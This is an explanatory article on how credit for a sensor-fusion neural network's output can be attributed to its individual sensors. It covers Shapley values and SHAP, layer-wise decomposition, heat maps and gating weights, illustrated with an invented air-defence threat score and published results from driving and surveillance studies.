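Some networks also contain normalisation layers, which rescale a group of numbers to a standard spread. One common kind subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, both computed from the current input. Suppose the group is 4 from the radar, 2 from the camera and 0 from the receiver. The radar's 4 becomes about 1.22. If the camera's number rises to 8, the average becomes 4 and the radar's 4 becomes 0, although the radar data has not changed.

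Attention layers go further and multiply one sensor's features by another's. Such a layer computes how relevant each piece of data is to the matter at hand and takes a weighted average accordingly. Say a radar feature $q$ is looking up two regions of a camera image, whose matching features ("keys") are 1 and 0 and whose contents ("values") are 10 and 0. The weight on the first region is

$$\frac{e^{q \times 1}}{e^{q \times 1} + e^{q \times 0}}$$

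With $q = 0$ the weight is 0.5 and the layer outputs 5.0. With $q = 2$ the weight is 0.88 and the output is 8.8. That output contains only camera data, but the radar caused the entire rise from 5.0. When Park and colleagues applied their method to a camera-radar network with attention, they could isolate a main term for each sensor, but they could not fully assign the remaining products of camera and radar features to either sensor.

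### Sensors that overlap, and data from the past

Two other difficulties would remain even if every layer were simple. One comes from sensors that usually agree. Suppose that in all the training recordings the radar and the camera supply the same number, $r = c$. Then $0.8r$, $0.8c$ and $0.4r + 0.4c$ give identical scores and losses. The random starting weights determine which version the network learns, and all three perform equally well on a validation set from the same recordings. Their outputs differ only when the sensors disagree, for instance in fog, which is when the engineer most needs to know which version the network learned.

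Overlap between sensors can also mislead an engineer who tests one finished network. If part of the network outputs the larger of the sensor values $r$ and $c$, removing either sensor changes nothing, so an engineer who removes them one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

The other difficulty is memory. *LiteFusion* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds on a camera-based detector called BEVFormer, which computes its overhead map of the scene partly from earlier maps. In a design like that, a clear camera frame can still affect the threat score ten seconds later, when fog has covered the camera. Blanking out the current frame would show little effect, and the engineer might wrongly rule out the camera. Memory also increases the number of input sets to test. Three sensors have eight possible sets, but counting each sensor at each of ten moments as a separate input gives 30 inputs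 and more than a billion sets.

### Eight scores and no single answer

Assume away the memory problem, and let the engineer measure the air-defence network's score for one aircraft with every possible set of sensors present. These scores are invented:

| Sensors present | Threat score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Radar | 0.30 |
| Camera | 0.20 |
| Receiver | 0.10 |
| Radar and camera | 0.40 |
| Radar and receiver | 0.70 |
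| Camera and receiver | 0.20 |
| All three | 0.90 |

The sensors together raise the score from 0.10 to 0.90, so there is 0.80 to explain. The engineer might measure each sensor's effect by adding it alone, or by removing it from the full set:

| Sensor | Effect of adding it alone | Effect of removing it from all three |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Camera | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Receiver | 0.00 | 0.50 |
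| Total | 0.30 | 1.40 |

Neither column adds up to 0.80, although the arithmetic in both is correct. The receiver accounts for none of the increase by the first measure and more than half of it by the second.

The reason is interaction. The radar alone adds 0.20 and the receiver alone adds nothing, but together they add 0.60, so 0.40 depends on having both, as with the fast aircraft that gave no identification. The other two pairs have no interaction. A final 0.10 appears only when all three sensors are present. The full breakdown is

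$$0.80 = \underbrace{0.20}_{\text{radar}} + \underbrace{0.10}_{\text{camera}} + \underbrace{0.40}_{\text{radar and receiver}} + \underbrace{0.10}_{\text{all three}}$$

Adding each sensor on its own misses the last two terms, so the measured effects sum to 0.30. Removing each sensor on its own counts the 0.40 term twice and the 0.10 term three times, so the effects sum to 1.40.

So 0.50 of the 0.80 belongs to no single sensor. Anyone who wants one number per sensor has to choose a rule for dividing that 0.50. The rule might split each interaction equally among the sensors involved, as the Shapley value from game theory does. It might instead give the 0.40 to the radar, because the receiver's data mean nothing without it, or to the receiver, because its data turned a doubtful track into an alarm. The eight scores are consistent with all of these rules. The receiver's contribution therefore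 has no single value until someone picks a rule, though engineers can still say that without the receiver the score would have been 0.40, too low to set off the alarm.

Engineers could avoid this problem by building networks without interactions, but they would lose some of the benefit of fusion. *MSCR* (2026) uses the term "synergistic information" for cues that appear only when modalities are combined, and cites recent work arguing that such cues are the main benefit of multimodal learning. If so, the part of the output that best justifies fusing the sensors is also the part that nobody can divide between them. The conditions that make sensors fail also interact. Cao and colleagues fitted a model to predict which of two single-sensor detectors would find an object. The joint effect of the object's distance and the number of LiDAR points on it was 0.087 on their scale, compared with 0.049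 for the entire separate effect of viewing direction.

The eight scores in the table also depend on how an absent receiver is represented. The network always needs numbers in the receiver's 16 places, and these are usually zeros. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) points out that zero-filled features can be very unlike anything the later layers processed in training, so the output may reflect how unusual the input is. Zeros are also ambiguous for a radio receiver, because one that is switched off and a working one that picks up nothing might both produce them. At the air-defence post, the second case is evidence of a threat.

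Training a separate network for each set of sensors would avoid the fake inputs, but it would not show how the fusion network uses each sensor. Park and colleagues warn that if a fusion network finds an object that a camera-only network misses, crediting the radar would be a clear error. The two networks learned from different inputs, and the fusion network may be using the camera data in a way that the camera-only network never learned.

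### How training can favour one sensor

The designer of a fusion network chooses which sensors go in, but training determines how much the output depends on each. In 2020, researchers reported that a network trained on several modalities together could do worse than the best network trained on just one of them, even though the joint network had more information.

In *Modality Competition*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) proved for a simplified case that when encoders for different modalities are trained together, some of them can fail to learn. Their network has a one-layer encoder for each of two modalities and adds the two sets of features before classifying. They call this late fusion, although it merges features rather than finished conclusions. In their model of the data, each modality is usually enough to identify the right class but occasionally isn't. Either encoder learns its modality's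 features well when trained alone. When trained together, the encoders compete, and the one that learns is the one whose random starting weights happen to match its modality's features better. In an experiment with product images and text, a text-only network beat the joint one, and the accuracy of the jointly trained image encoder fell to zero for some classes.

The shared loss explains much of this. Suppose the final sum is $z_{\text{radar}} + z_{\text{camera}}$ and the score $p$ is its sigmoid. With the loss that the air-defence network uses, the slope that determines the correction to a camera weight $w$ is

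$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = (p - y)\,\frac{\partial z_{\text{camera}}}{\partial w}$$

The factor $p - y$ is the error of the combined score. If the radar's part of the network learns quickly and brings the score for real threats to 0.95, the size of the error falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and the camera's corrections become about a tenth as large. The camera encoder may still be poor, but the remaining loss is too small to improve it much. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) gives a similar account and links it to the "greedy learner hypothesis", the idea that training favours whichever modality lowers the loss fastest. *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* (2026) calls the imbalance a structural property of joint training. It also argues that many methods for correcting the imbalance are unreliable, because they judge each modality by joint-network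 signals that the dominant modality has already distorted.

*AIM* (2025) measured how joint training affects performance on sound and video. Sound, the stronger modality, did about as well as when trained alone, but video did much worse.

The clearest measurement for driving sensors comes from *CCF* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studied a detector that makes one set of guesses about objects from camera images and another from LiDAR, then refines both. During training, a matching procedure assigns each real object to the guess that fits it best, and only those guesses are trained to locate objects. On average, each training sample had 9.375 matched LiDAR guesses and 0.25 matched camera guesses, a ratio of 37.5 to 1. When tested separately after training, the LiDAR guesses scored 67.75% mAP and the camera guesses 18.44%.

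Part of that gap is a real limitation of cameras. The camera guesses were off by 1.78 metres in distance on average, even in clear daytime scenes like those in training, though their positions within the image were more accurate than those of the LiDAR detector's boxes. LiDAR gets nearly all the assignments because its distances are better, which leaves the camera side with little training that could improve its own distances. In Huang and colleagues' proof, the winner was an accident of the starting weights, but that doesn't seem to be the case here.

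Another way to look for reliance on one sensor is to remove sensors from a finished network. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*, give these mAP scores on nuScenes:

| Detector | All sensors | LiDAR removed | All cameras removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 0.0 | 61.6 |
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 0.2 | 58.8 |
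| DeepInteraction | 69.9 | 0.0 | 53.9 |
| MetaBEV | 68.0 | 39.0 | 63.6 |
| CMT | 70.3 | 38.3 | 61.7 |

With all sensors, the five detectors score within four points of one another, so ordinary accuracy tests wouldn't show that three of them fail without LiDAR. BEVFusion's camera data were usable, since the version trained with cameras alone scored 33.3%.

BEVFusion's row also shows the problem of the eight threat scores, this time with real data. Assuming it would score 0 with no sensors, cameras alone add 0.2 points and LiDAR alone adds 58.8, a total of 59.0. Removing the cameras from the full system lowers the score by 9.7 points and removing LiDAR lowers it by 68.3, a total of 78.0. Neither total matches the actual score of 68.5, and the cameras' contribution is either 0.2 or 9.7 points, depending on the measure.

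The fall to 0.2 probably makes the network seem to use its cameras less than it does in normal operation, because it was never trained with an empty LiDAR input. MetaBEV and CMT were trained with sensors randomly withheld, and both detectors keep more than half of their score without LiDAR. Zhang and colleagues withheld LiDAR from a quarter of their training samples and cameras from another quarter, which, together with design changes, raised scores without LiDAR from 0.0 to as high as 34.7. Wu and colleagues' count of assignments is stronger evidence of neglect, because it comes from the training process and involves no artificial inputs.

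### Why high-level fusion is harder still

All of these measurements come from object detection or simpler classification. Raz and colleagues point out that the difficulties of neural networks compound those of fusion itself, which include uncertainty, very different kinds of sources, and several tiers of processing that affect one another.

In many high-level systems, the inputs are already estimates. A network that assesses threats might take in a track, an identity label and a spotter's report. If the threat score is attributed mainly to the track, the engineer still has to find out how the tracker combined the radar and camera data, and whether it matched the radar echoes to the right objects in the camera image. The identity label may depend on the same radar data, so the radar can affect the score in two ways. Feedback also makes tracing harder. If an early radar-based score made the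 system turn the camera towards an aircraft, and the camera image then raised the score, some of the camera's contribution exists only because of the radar.

Situations also take time to develop. A detector can usually find a car from a second or two of data, but an aircraft testing the edge of defended airspace might show a pattern only over twenty minutes. At one radar sweep every four seconds, that is 300 sweeps, plus the data from the camera and the receiver. The sweep that pushed the score above 0.5 may have added very little to it, while the aircraft's third turn might have mattered most, but only because of the two turns before it.

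Threats also often have no agreed correct label. Two experienced officers could look at the same tracks and disagree about whether the pilot was hostile, lost or testing the defences, and then they would also disagree about which sensor the network should have relied on. Tracing what the network did doesn't strictly require a correct label, but the removal tests above measured changes in accuracy, which does. Without one, an engineer can still measure how far a threat score falls when the receiver is removed, but nobody may be able to tell whether the fall made the score more or less accurate.

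## The case for explaining a trained network by crediting its sensors

The air-defence network's score rises from 0.10 to 0.90, and 0.50 of that rise belongs to no single sensor, so anyone who wants one number per sensor has to pick a rule for dividing the 0.50. Many researchers keep the accurate network, choose such a rule, and calculate each sensor's credit after training. They call the set of credits an attribution, and they call methods that work on a trained network "post hoc".

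The main argument for this approach is that it preserves the network's accuracy. Park and colleagues, who developed Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition, point out that models built to be readable need restrictions on their structure. A common restriction is to make the output a sum of separate functions, one for each input. Such a sum can't represent interactions between inputs, which they consider essential in perception with several sensors. A post hoc method explains the network after training without changing its weights, so its accuracy stays the same. An organisation that already uses a fusion network could also explain it without retraining it and repeating all its tests.

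### The proposal for high-level fusion

Raz and colleagues propose explaining their hypothetical three-sensor network with SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), a family of post hoc techniques that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. According to Raz and colleagues, SHAP would give an analytical expression that links the input values directly to the output. Fusion experts could then check whether the network is consistent with their knowledge of the domain.

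For the invented air-defence alarm, the expression would be

$$0.90 \approx 0.10 + \underbrace{0.43}_{\text{radar}} + \underbrace{0.13}_{\text{camera}} + \underbrace{0.23}_{\text{receiver}}$$

The 0.10 is the score with no sensors, and the other terms are the credits. An air-defence expert would probably find them reasonable, since a fast approach is strong evidence of a threat and the lack of an identification signal makes it stronger. But if the camera had a credit of 0.40 on a day when thick fog hid the aircraft, the expert would have good reason to be suspicious. Perhaps most of the attacks in the training recordings happened in fog, and the network learned to treat fog as a sign of attack. An accuracy test on similar recordings wouldn't reveal this.

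The expression applies to one aircraft. The range formula always gives the radar a weight of 0.8, but SHAP has to calculate new credits for each approach. To judge the network as a whole, the experts could average the size of each sensor's credit over 1,000 approaches, ignoring whether the sensor raised or lowered the score.

The article presents the idea without calculating any credits. It also doesn't specify what to do when experts disagree with the credits. The network might have learned something false or found a real pattern the experts didn't know about, and the credits alone can't show which.

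### The Shapley value

SHAP takes its rule from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in 1953 how to divide a group's winnings among players who earned them jointly. Here the players are the sensors, and the winnings are the 0.80 rise in the threat score. Suppose the engineer switches on the sensors one at a time and credits each with the change in the score when it comes on. The credits depend on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over every possible order. Three sensors have six orders:

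| Order of switching on | Radar adds | Camera adds | Receiver adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar, camera, receiver | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Radar, receiver, camera | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Camera, radar, receiver | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Camera, receiver, radar | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Receiver, radar, camera | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Receiver, camera, radar | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

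Each order adds up to 0.80, and so do the averages, apart from rounding. The usual formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$\phi_i$ is the credit for sensor $i$, $N$ is the full set of $n$ sensors, and $S$ is any set that leaves out sensor $i$, including the empty set. $|S|$ is the number of sensors in $S$, and $v(S)$ is the network's score when only those sensors are present. The square bracket is the change in score when sensor $i$ joins the sensors in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the sensors in $S$ come on before sensor $i$. An exclamation mark after a whole number means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to that number, so $3! = 6$, and $0!$ counts as 1.

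With three sensors, the fraction is 1/3 when $S$ contains none or both of the other sensors and 1/6 when it contains one. The calculations are

$$\phi_{\text{radar}} = \tfrac13(0.20) + \tfrac16(0.20) + \tfrac16(0.60) + \tfrac13(0.70) \approx 0.43$$

$$\phi_{\text{camera}} = \tfrac13(0.10) + \tfrac16(0.10) + \tfrac16(0.10) + \tfrac13(0.20) \approx 0.13$$

$$\phi_{\text{receiver}} = \tfrac13(0.00) + \tfrac16(0.40) + \tfrac16(0.00) + \tfrac13(0.50) \approx 0.23$$

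The receiver's credit is half of the 0.40 that it produces jointly with the radar, plus a third of the 0.10 that needs all three sensors.

Why accept this rule over any other? Advocates usually answer with Shapley's proof that it is the only one that meets four conditions:

- The credits add up to the whole change in the score.
- A sensor that never changes the score gets zero.
- Two sensors that add the same amount to every set of the others get equal credit.
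- If a score is the sum of two other scores, each sensor's credit is the sum of its credits for those two.

These conditions are hard to object to in the abstract, but together they force the even split of the 0.40. That part of the score is zero with either the radar or the receiver alone and 0.40 with both, so the two sensors are interchangeable and must share it equally. An engineer who would rather give all of it to the radar has to reject at least one condition. People can accept the proof and still disagree about whether the conditions suit a particular question. For example, someone who wants to know what would happen without the receiver can't find out by subtracting its credit. That would give 0.67, which is still an alarm, but the network's actual score without the receiver is 0.40.

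### The baseline

Seven of the eight scores need something in place of the missing sensors' data. This substitute is the baseline. The engineer could use zeros, or the average of the sensor's past data. SHAP usually draws on a background sample of real examples. If $x$ is the current input, $f$ is the network and $b^{(1)}, \dots, b^{(m)}$ are $m$ recorded approaches, the score with only the sensors in $S$ present is

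$$v(S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} f\bigl(x_S,\; b^{(k)}_{\text{rest}}\bigr)$$

To get the score for the radar alone, the engineer keeps the current radar data and fills in the camera and receiver data from a recorded approach. The engineer repeats this with every recording in the sample and averages the scores. The score with no sensors is the network's average score for the sample.

The choice of background sample can completely change a sensor's credit. Suppose the current aircraft is silent on every frequency. If the sample consists of airliners that all identify themselves, the silence is unusual and the receiver may get a large credit. If the sample consists entirely of silent aircraft with the same receiver data as the current aircraft, replacing the data changes nothing and the receiver's credit is exactly zero. Both calculations are correct, but they compare the aircraft with different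 traffic, so engineers need to report the background sample along with the credits.

Drawing the replacement data separately from the current data also assumes that the sensors are independent, as Park and colleagues point out, and can create combinations that never occur in reality.

### The cost of the calculation

Each added sensor doubles the number of sets. Three sensors have 8, ten have 1,024 and twenty have 1,048,576. If one run of the network takes a tenth of a second and the baseline is a single fixed value, computing the credits takes less than a second for three sensors, about 100 seconds for ten and about 29 hours for twenty. If the baseline is instead a background sample of 100 recordings, the seven incomplete sets for three sensors need 100 runs each, and the complete set needs one. Those 701 runs take about 70 seconds, more than twice the half-minute the operator has. Running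 many copies of the network in parallel would shorten the wait.

Engineers can also estimate the credits without trying every set. The simplest way is to average over some randomly chosen orders. For the receiver, the amounts in the table above have a standard deviation of about 0.24, so the typical error with 100 random orders would be about 0.024. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so cutting it tenfold takes 100 times as many orders. In the 30-input example from the discussion of memory, trying every set would take more than a billion runs, but 100 random orders with a fixed baseline need only about 3,000.

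Kernel SHAP, one of the techniques that Lundberg and Lee proposed, turns the problem into fitting a line. It looks for the credits that make the sum

$$g(S) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i$$

match the network's scores as closely as possible, where $\phi_0$ is the score with no sensors. The sum has to match exactly for the empty set and the full set, and the method gives the sets in between particular weights. With three sensors, those weights are all equal. If the engineer does the fit with all eight threat scores, the answer is again 0.43, 0.13 and 0.23. With many sensors, Kernel SHAP fits the sum to a sample of sets, so the answer is an estimate.

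Both methods need only the network's inputs and outputs, so an independent tester can use them without access to the weights. Other SHAP methods, such as Deep SHAP, use the network's internal calculations to approximate the credits much faster.

### An experiment with a descending vehicle

*Exploring Explainable Artificial Intelligence to aid Systems Engineers in Design and Evaluation* (Raz, Matsumoto and Costa, 2022) describes a related experiment with actual credits. In the simulation, a high-speed vehicle without thrust has to make an emergency descent from 30 km to 3 km as quickly as possible. It starts at 3 km a second and has to be in level flight at the end (Raz, 2023, *Test and Evaluation of AI Systems with Explainable AI and Counterfactuals*).

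A neural network steers by setting the vehicle's angle of attack, the angle at which the vehicle meets the oncoming air, which must stay within 20 degrees either way. The network learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions in 500,000 simulated attempts from varied starting conditions and adjusting its weights to earn more reward. The reward depended on the distance to the target and on the flight-path angle, the angle between the vehicle's direction of travel and the horizontal.

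The researchers then applied SHAP to 1,000 trajectories, with time, altitude, velocity and flight-path angle as the inputs. Altitude and velocity mattered most. Low altitude and high velocity pushed the network's output toward a change in the angle of attack, while high altitude pushed it away from one.

Experts could check this result against their knowledge. The effect of altitude is plausible, because the air at 30 km is less than 2% as dense as at sea level, so changing the angle there produces much less force at a given speed. The low rank of the flight-path angle is more surprising, because the vehicle has to finish with that angle at zero and the reward depended partly on it. The flight-path angle may matter a great deal in the last part of the descent and still rank low on average over whole trajectories. An engineer could test this by calculating the credits separately for the final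 few kilometres.

However, the experiment applied SHAP to a controller, not a fusion network. The controller's four inputs are clean numbers with clear physical meanings, and it doesn't have to merge images with radar echoes or match data to objects. The experiment shows that SHAP can produce credits that an expert can discuss, but it leaves open whether experts could use credits for whole sensors equally well. A credit such as "the camera contributed 0.13" is much harder to check against physics than a claim about altitude.

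In the same presentation, Raz and colleagues describe an application that comes closer to assessing a situation. Two AI players compete in microRTS, a simple strategy game with workers, light and heavy fighting units, and resources to collect. A neural network predicts which player is winning, and SHAP and another statistical method identify the features that contribute most to the predicted chance of winning. The idea was then to change the advantage those features reveal and so shift the balance of the game. This offers a way to check whether the features were credited correctly. The air-defence post has no such check, since nobody can replay a real attack with one aircraft removed. But the game supplies a complete and accurate map, so this work doesn't test sensor fusion either.

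### Splitting the calculation by sensor

In November 2025, Park and colleagues published Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition, a method designed for networks that fuse sensors. It traces each sensor's contribution through the network's calculation for a single case, whereas SHAP compares the outputs for different sets of sensors. The method needs two runs of the network, regardless of the number of sensors.

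The first run uses the data from all the sensors. For each activation function, the program records the ratio of its output to its input:

$$c = \frac{\text{output}}{\text{input}}$$

For a ReLU, the ratio is 1 if the unit was on and 0 if it was off. In the second run, the program replaces each activation function with multiplication by the recorded ratio. The network then contains only fixed multiplications and additions, so the program can carry separate totals for each sensor all the way to the output. Biases and other constants go into a remainder. For a camera-radar network $F$ with inputs $x_c$ and $x_r$, the result is

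$$F(x_c, x_r) = h_{\text{camera}} + h_{\text{radar}} + h_{\text{remainder}}$$

The ReLU unit that received 0.6 from the radar, 0.6 from the camera and a bias of −1 is a useful test because removing either sensor reduced its output from 0.2 to 0. With both sensors present the unit is on, so its ratio is 1. The method therefore splits its output into 0.6 for the radar, 0.6 for the camera and −1 for the remainder. If the next layer multiplies by 4 and subtracts 2, the parts become 2.4, 2.4 and −6, which correctly add up to −1.2. If the radar had supplied only 0.3, the unit would have been off and all three parts would have been zero.

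When a normalisation layer subtracts the average of a group of numbers, the program can subtract the average of each sensor's part separately, because these averages add up to the average of the whole. Standard deviations don't add up like this, so the program saves the standard deviation from the first run and divides every part by it. Park and colleagues argue that this keeps the parts comparable, since it scales them all equally.

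Tests of the method used SimpleBEV, a network that marks the areas occupied by vehicles on an overhead map, and 6,019 samples from the nuScenes driving dataset. The method produces a separate map for each sensor. In one example, the radar's map shows a vehicle clearly while the camera's map gives it little confidence. Negative values show where a sensor's data worked against marking a vehicle.

Park and colleagues tested whether the maps were separate by replacing one sensor's data with data from an unrelated scene, while keeping the recorded ratios from the original scene. They then measured the correlation between each sensor's maps from before and after the change. A correlation of 1 means the pattern stayed the same, and 0 means the new pattern had no linear relation to the old one.

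| Sensors in the network | Sensor replaced | Correlation for the replaced sensor's map | Correlation for the other sensor's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar and camera | Radar | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Radar and camera | Camera | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| LiDAR and camera | LiDAR | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| LiDAR and camera | Camera | 0.44 | 1.00 |

Without the fixed ratios and standard deviations, replacing the radar data lowered the correlation for the camera's map to 0.76, and replacing the camera data lowered the correlation for the radar's map to 0.22. In a network with radar, LiDAR and camera, Park and colleagues replaced the data from two sensors at a time. The third sensor's map again had a correlation of 1.00, and the replaced sensors' maps had correlations from 0.03 to 0.23.

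The values of 1.00 show that the separation works as designed, since one sensor's data can't enter another's total when the ratios are fixed. The first column of correlations is more informative because the design doesn't guarantee those numbers. The camera's correlation of 0.44 in the LiDAR-camera network is fairly high for images from an unrelated scene, possibly because the new images still pass through units whose on-off settings came from the old scene.

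The remainder, which picked out some vehicles by itself, is harder to interpret. Park and colleagues say it contains constant effects and interactions, mostly from fixing the activation functions. They also tried dividing it between the sensors, and one rule does this according to the sizes of the sensors' contributions at each unit. In the ReLU example, the radar and the camera each take half of the −1 and end with 0.1. If the radar had supplied 0.9 and the camera 0.3, the radar would take a quarter of the −1 and end with 0.65, and the camera would end with −0.45. With this rule, the correlations for replaced sensors in the radar-camera network were 0.08 and 0.18, slightly higher than without it. Park and colleagues leave a fuller study of such rules to future work.

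Attention layers are a bigger limitation because they multiply features from different sensors. The method assigns a product to a sensor only if both factors come from that sensor, or if one does and the other is a constant. All other products go into the remainder. In CRN, a camera-radar network with attention, the sensors' main terms passed the replacement test about as well as in SimpleBEV, with correlations of 0.06 and 0.16 for the replaced sensors. Park and colleagues still say that the mixed products need more research. These products matter for threat assessment, where the most important evidence may be a combination, such as a fast approach and radio silence.

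Park and colleagues expect their method to help engineers notice when a single sensor fails, before it causes a serious error, and to provide evidence for certifying driver-assistance systems. They also warn that a clear division of credit doesn't mean the network's output is right. A network could mark a vehicle that isn't there, and the method would still divide the credit clearly between the camera and the radar.

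### Heat maps for video and radio

A credit of 0.13 for the camera doesn't say which part of the image mattered. Heat maps address this by colouring each area according to its influence on the network. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, starts from the feature maps in one of the network's layers. Each map $A^k$ is a grid of numbers showing where in the image a particular feature appears. The program works out how much the output would change with a small increase in each map, averages this over the grid to get a weight $\alpha_k$, and calculates

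$$L = \text{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr)$$

Suppose two maps have weights of 2 and −1. A position where their values are 3 and 4 gets $2 \times 3 - 1 \times 4 = 2$ and appears on the heat map. A position where the values are 1 and 4 gets −2, which the ReLU turns into zero. Park and colleagues combined this method with their decomposition to show which areas of the overhead map mattered in the radar's part of the calculation.

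Radio signals are more difficult because they may not correspond to any part of the image. *Visualizations of Fusion of Electro Optical (EO) and Passive Radio-Frequency (PRF) Data* (Vakil, Blasch and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem using ESCAPE, a dataset from the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the Michigan Tech Research Institute that contains recordings of vehicles trying to evade tracking. In one scenario, a vehicle drives into a garage in plain view while an identical one enters from behind a line of trees. The hidden vehicle then drives out, and the network has to recognise that it isn't the one filmed going in. Passive radio receivers, which detect signals without transmitting any, can supply evidence that the video lacks.

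The researchers processed the video to highlight movement and turned the radio signals into histograms, charts of how often different signal values occur. Their heat-map method needed a single image, so they laid each histogram over the video frame from the same moment. Each of three scenarios gave 1,120 combined images for training a network. In the heat maps, a bright area over a vehicle indicates that the network relied on the video, and one over the histogram indicates that it relied on the radio data.

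Vakil and colleagues sorted the heat maps by hand into video-focused, radio-focused and fusion-focused maps, the last of which highlighted both kinds of data. Video-focused maps were the most common and occurred mainly when the target was in view. Fusion-focused maps often appeared when the target was hidden but another possible target was visible. Radio-focused maps were the rarest. These results fit what someone who knew the scenarios would expect. They also agreed with an earlier analysis that used a different method and found video to be the more important source.

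The sorting is a weakness. The researchers call it subjective and suggest having many people vote on each map. The method also gives up the main advantage of post hoc explanation, because the researchers had to train a new network on the combined images to get the heat maps. The new network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was mostly in the low to mid 0.8s and never went above 0.9, while an earlier fusion network had scored 1.0. The heat maps therefore explain the less accurate network, and the more accurate one may use the radio data differently.

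Vakil's later dissertation, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable Heterogeneous Fusion Performance for Target Tracking* (2025), describes an attempt to use these heat maps in training. The aim was to make a network rely more on the radio data by having it generate similar maps. The generated maps were poor, which Vakil attributes to too little training data.

The dissertation also compares more than thirty fusion networks that use different combinations of video, radio, sound and ground vibration, and gives numerical scores for each sensor's impact. Vakil dropped two ways of processing the sound data from the main experiments because their impact scores stayed at or below 0.06 and fell during training. The best networks used all four kinds of data and had an F1 score of 0.98, only slightly above the 0.97 of a network with just video and radio. Of the two best networks, the one that needed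 less computation used about 182 billion arithmetic operations, compared with 68 billion for the video-radio network. Vakil attributes the impact scores to SHAP in one chapter and to DiCE, a method based on counterfactual examples, in another, which makes them hard to compare with Shapley values from other studies.

### Reading the weights inside the network

Some fusion networks calculate a weight for each sensor as part of their normal operation, and engineers can read these weights as a measure of reliance without extra runs. *Li-ViP3D++* (Halinkovic, Masarykova and colleagues, 2026) describes such a network for driverless cars. The network detects road users with cameras and LiDAR, tracks them, and predicts their paths over the next six seconds.

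The network keeps a list of numbers, called a query, for each object it is tracking. At every time step, it gathers camera features and LiDAR features from around the object's estimated position. A small set of layers, the gate, takes in both sets of features and the query, and outputs two numbers, $g_{\text{camera}}$ and $g_{\text{LiDAR}}$. The network converts them into weights that add up to 1:

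$$\gamma_{\text{LiDAR}} = \frac{e^{g_{\text{LiDAR}}}}{e^{g_{\text{camera}}} + e^{g_{\text{LiDAR}}}}$$

If the gate outputs 0.4 for the camera and 0 for LiDAR, the weights are about 0.60 and 0.40. The network multiplies each sensor's features by its weight before merging them. Because every object has its own weights, an engineer could see that the network gave more weight to the cameras for a distant cyclist and to LiDAR for a nearby truck. Halinkovic and colleagues say the gate allocates confidence between the sensors for each object and makes the source of the network's improvement easier to interpret.

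Halinkovic and colleagues also tested a version without the gate, in which both sensors always had equal importance. Its end-to-end prediction accuracy, which rises when the network finds real road users and falls when it makes false detections, was 0.487, compared with 0.505 for the full network. The ratio of false detections rose from 6.9% to 7.7%, but mean average precision was slightly better, at 62.4% compared with 61.6%. They conclude that the gate makes the network more selective. The differences are small, so most of what the network can do doesn't depend on how the gate weights the sensors.

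The weights measure only part of each sensor's influence. After merging the new features, the network adds the result to the object's query, which already contains camera and LiDAR data from earlier moments. A LiDAR weight of 0.40 therefore applies only to the latest data. If the LiDAR failed and its weight fell to zero, earlier LiDAR data could still affect the network's prediction of the cyclist's path.

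## The case for testing with what-if scenarios

An engineer who reads a LiDAR weight of 0.40 inside a network still doesn't know what the network would predict if the LiDAR failed. The direct way to find out is to run the network with the LiDAR disconnected. On this view, trust in a fusion network should rest mainly on how it behaves under conditions a tester chooses, and much less on explanations of its internal calculations. People already license pilots this way. An examiner can't trace how a pilot's brain reaches a decision, but can watch what the pilot does when an engine fails in a simulator.

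### Why an 80/20 split is not enough

Raz and colleagues argue that holding back 20% of the data for validation cannot by itself guarantee that a network is fit for purpose. The training and validation data come from the same collection, so anything missing from that collection is missing from both.

A hypothetical case from Barclay Brown's book *Engineering Intelligent Systems* (2022) illustrates this. A network is trained mostly on military vehicles, which are typically green. If it is then shown a green school bus, it may well classify the bus as a military vehicle, because its training data included no green buses.

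Suppose the collection has 10,000 images, in which every military vehicle is green and no civilian one is. A network that classified vehicles by colour alone would get all 2,000 validation images right. That result would give 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 0.15%, but only for vehicles from the same source. In a town where one vehicle in twenty is a green bus, the network would be wrong at least 5% of the time. Adding images from the same source wouldn't reveal this problem, nor would dividing the images differently between training and validation.

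*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) gives Major General Daniel Simpson's account of a real case of this kind, involving an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program. The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost straight above. On the new data it was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%. Because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, the episode doesn't show which change caused the errors.

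An overall accuracy figure can also hide a known weakness. Military Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 on Maven, a US military system that identifies objects in surveillance data. Maven was right about 60% of the time overall, compared with 84% for human analysts, but less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. These figures are probably out of date, but they show why a commander would want separate results for each condition.

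### Removing a sensor on purpose

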